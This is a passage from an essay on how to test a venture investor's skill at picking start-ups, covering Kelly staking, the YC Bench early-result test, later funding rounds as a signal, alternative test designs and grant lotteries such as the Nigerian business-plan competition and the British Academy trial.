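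A fund can run the same kind of comparison on its investor by calculating what the top 20 proposals would have returned with equal stakes, and then with the stakes the investor recorded. The difference is due to staking. It can also check whether the stakes fit the investor's own probabilities. For a single bet that pays a multiple of M with probability p and otherwise nothing, the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run, recommends staking

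share of the fund = (p × M − 1) / (M − 1)

At a 30% chance of a fivefold return, the Kelly stake is 12.5% of the fund. An investor who wrongly thinks the chance is 70% would stake 62.5%. Real stakes should be smaller when an investor holds several companies that may fail together.

Since one enormous win could outweigh six years of choices, the returns themselves shouldn't decide whether the investor passes.

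### Can early results stand in for late ones?

Benhenda (2026), in *YC Bench*, proposes a test that takes months rather than 13 years. Forecasters try to pick the top tenth of a batch of Y Combinator start-ups before Demo Day, when the founders pitch to investors. The first batch had 196 companies. As a baseline, Benhenda ranked them by how many Google results mentioned their websites before the programme's application deadline. Fourteen of the baseline's top 20 were also in the final top 20, compared with about two expected from random picks.

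The result is much less impressive once we look at how the final score works:

final score = the larger of the traction score and 0.05 × Google mentions during the programme

The traction score is based on revenue, users and similar evidence of demand, but only 11 companies had one. For the other 185, the final score was a count of Google mentions. At least eight of the 14 correct picks came from this second group, and those picks show only that companies with many mentions in the autumn still had many in the winter.

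The baseline also found six of the 11 companies with traction data, while random selection would find about one. This is better evidence, because the traction score doesn't use Google mentions. But the traction data came from a widely shared investor's guide and from LinkedIn posts, so companies that were good at getting attention may have been more likely to appear among the 11. A future version could avoid both problems by collecting revenue from every company and leaving web mentions out of the target.

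Later funding is a more natural early measure. Jang and Kaplan report return multiples, as of December 2022, for 89 of the Chicago fund's investments. The last two rows are subsets of the second row.

| Venture capital raised | Investments | Average multiple | Median multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 million | 63 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| At least $10 million | 26 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| At least $25 million | 13 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
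| At least $50 million | 5 | 9.7 | 8.2 |

Half of the companies that raised at least $10 million were worth more than three times what the fund had paid, compared with about 10% of the rest. A round of that size is therefore a useful sign of progress, although many of the valuations probably came from the funding rounds. A $1 million round is a much weaker sign, because the fund's team scores predicted rounds of that size but not larger ones.

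The pension fund can still use early results to give the investor feedback and check that the records are complete. It could also agree in advance to stop the test if the investor's favourites do clearly worse than the rest after three years. But a good early result shouldn't count as a pass until researchers have shown that people who predict early funding well also predict large successes.

### Quicker and cheaper designs

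Live forecasts aren't the only option. The alternatives each save time or money, but identify something different.

| Design | Results after | What it can identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised past deals | Days | Ability to sort old cases | The judge may recognise them |
| Live sealed forecasts | Years | Discrimination and calibration | Slow |
| Paired choices | Years | Discrimination between similar companies | Most pairs contain no success |
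| Paper portfolios | Years | Selection and staking together | Imaginary prices and access |
| Lottery for borderline proposals | Years | Effect of the investor's money and help | Costs real money |

Testing an investor on past deals is quick because the outcomes already exist, but hiding those outcomes is difficult. Even after Chen and colleagues anonymised their founder profiles, a model with web search could still identify 15% of the successful founders, down from 77% before anonymisation. In smaller trials, unsuccessful founders were about a third as likely to be recognisable, so finding a founder familiar would be a clue to success. The dataset also seems to leave out companies with middling results, such as those sold for a modest sum, which would make it easier to tell successes from failures than it is in practice.

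Scores alone can't show how much this kind of leak improved a forecaster's results. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proves this for language models that predict events from before the end of their training. The observed error equals the error the model would make without leaked answers, minus the reduction those answers provide. A Brier score of 0.08 could therefore come from a model that had no leak, or from one that would have scored 0.09 without a leak that lowered its score by 0.01. Asking more questions measures the 0.08 more precisely but doesn't show which is true. That takes other evidence, such as results from a model that certainly hasn't seen the answers, or a comparison of events just before and just after the training data end. With a human judge, the nearest equivalent is to ask which company each profile describes and discard the profiles they identify correctly.

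In a paired choice, the investor sees two proposals from the same industry and year and says which will do better, without having to estimate probabilities. Paired choices work well for studying particular disagreements, such as whether a strong founder matters more than strong sales. But if 10% of proposals succeed, only 18% of random pairs contain exactly one success. An investor who judged 100 separate pairs a year and chose correctly in 58% of the pairs with one success would need about 18 years to show that this was better than chance. Ranking all 200 proposals each year would take only six years, because a ranking compares every success with every failure.

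In a paper portfolio, the investor chooses companies and stakes without spending any money. This suits someone who hasn't yet raised a fund. The investor's reputation also can't help the companies if nobody knows which ones were chosen. However, the founders might have refused the investor's money or wanted a higher price, and people may take risks with imaginary money that they wouldn't take with their own.

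### Funding borderline proposals by lottery

None of these designs can show what the investor's money and help would have done for a company they declined. Using a lottery to decide which companies to fund can show this, at least for companies near the borderline.

The Nigerian competition chose some of its winners at random, as McKenzie (2017) describes in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*. Almost 24,000 people applied. The organisers chose the best plans outright, then drew 729 more winners from 1,841 other semi-finalists. Grants averaged about $50,000. Among the people in the draw who had wanted to start a new firm, 34% of winners had one with at least ten workers three years after applying, compared with 11% of losers. Because the draw was random, this gap of 23 percentage points is good evidence of the grants' effect.

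The investor in our example could back 15 companies outright each year, choose 20 more that they find hard to choose between, and fund five of those by lottery. The difference between the lottery's winners and losers estimates the effect of backing. The difference between the 15 outright choices and the five lottery winners estimates the effect of selection, because both groups received money and help. With five winners a year, though, one firm would need more than 20 years to detect even a doubling of the success rate from 10% to 20%, so several firms would have to pool their results.

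Lotteries for research grants illustrate the same difficulty. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 to choose among applicants who pass a first review. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared 88 winners and losers over an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, but the 95% interval ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so the money could have reduced output by a third or raised it by more than a third. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, told Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre that the results were inconclusive but an important proof of concept.

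The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a larger trial in 2022. Its Fellows first decide which applications are good enough, and about 60% pass. A lottery then allocates the grants, which went to 244 of more than 1,200 applicants in the 2025–26 round. In *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the Academy announced that it would continue the trial until 2028, partly because three years had been too short to see the long-term results of two-year grants.

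A lottery does little harm if the judges can't tell the borderline cases apart anyway. Wang cites an Australian study of 620 funded grants, in which 59% would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. Applicants may also mind a lottery less than one would expect. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) surveyed applicants to the New Zealand scheme, who favoured the lottery by about two to one, according to Wang.

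### Objections from investors

Many investors would rightly refuse to leave their best deals to chance. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) similarly criticises funders who draw lots among everyone above a minimum standard, because a clearly better proposal can lose to a worse one. The Nigerian organisers avoided much of this problem by funding the top plans first. But a lottery among borderline companies doesn't show how much an investor helps the best ones. A famous backer might matter little to a company that everyone wants to fund, or might help it more than it would help any other company.

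The test may also change which founders apply. After the British Academy introduced its lottery, applications rose by about 70%, and Thomas, Barnett and Emond, in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, found an especially large rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Founders might similarly seek out or avoid an investor who draws lots. Comparing the investor's picks with the same year's pool accounts for a general change in quality, but the test would then measure their skill on a different kind of proposal from those they usually see.

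The investor's judgement may also change, because someone who has to write down 200 probabilities will probably think more carefully and may stop relying on intuition altogether. The fund could ask for probabilities on a random half of the proposals and check whether the investor chooses differently in the other half. If they do, the test measures how the investor judges when keeping records, and a client who values the result should ask them to continue to do so.

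Good investors may also see no reason to take part. One who is already famous and has clients waiting has little to gain, so a refusal is weak evidence of poor judgement, and a disappointing average among volunteers wouldn't show that the best investors lack skill. Judging 200 proposals a year would take only 33 hours at ten minutes each, which is roughly what the Nigerian judges spent on each first-round application. People without a record have the most to gain. A junior partner, for example, could seal forecasts for several years at one firm and show them to clients when raising a first fund.

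The objection that markets change is the hardest to answer. Comparing companies within each year accounts for booms and crashes, but not for changes in what makes a company succeed. An investor who passes after 13 years has shown that they could judge companies from the first six years, but the market may have changed since then. Continuing the test helps, because each year another set of proposals reaches its final date, and a decline in skill would eventually show in the results, but by then the investor would have placed several more years of bets.
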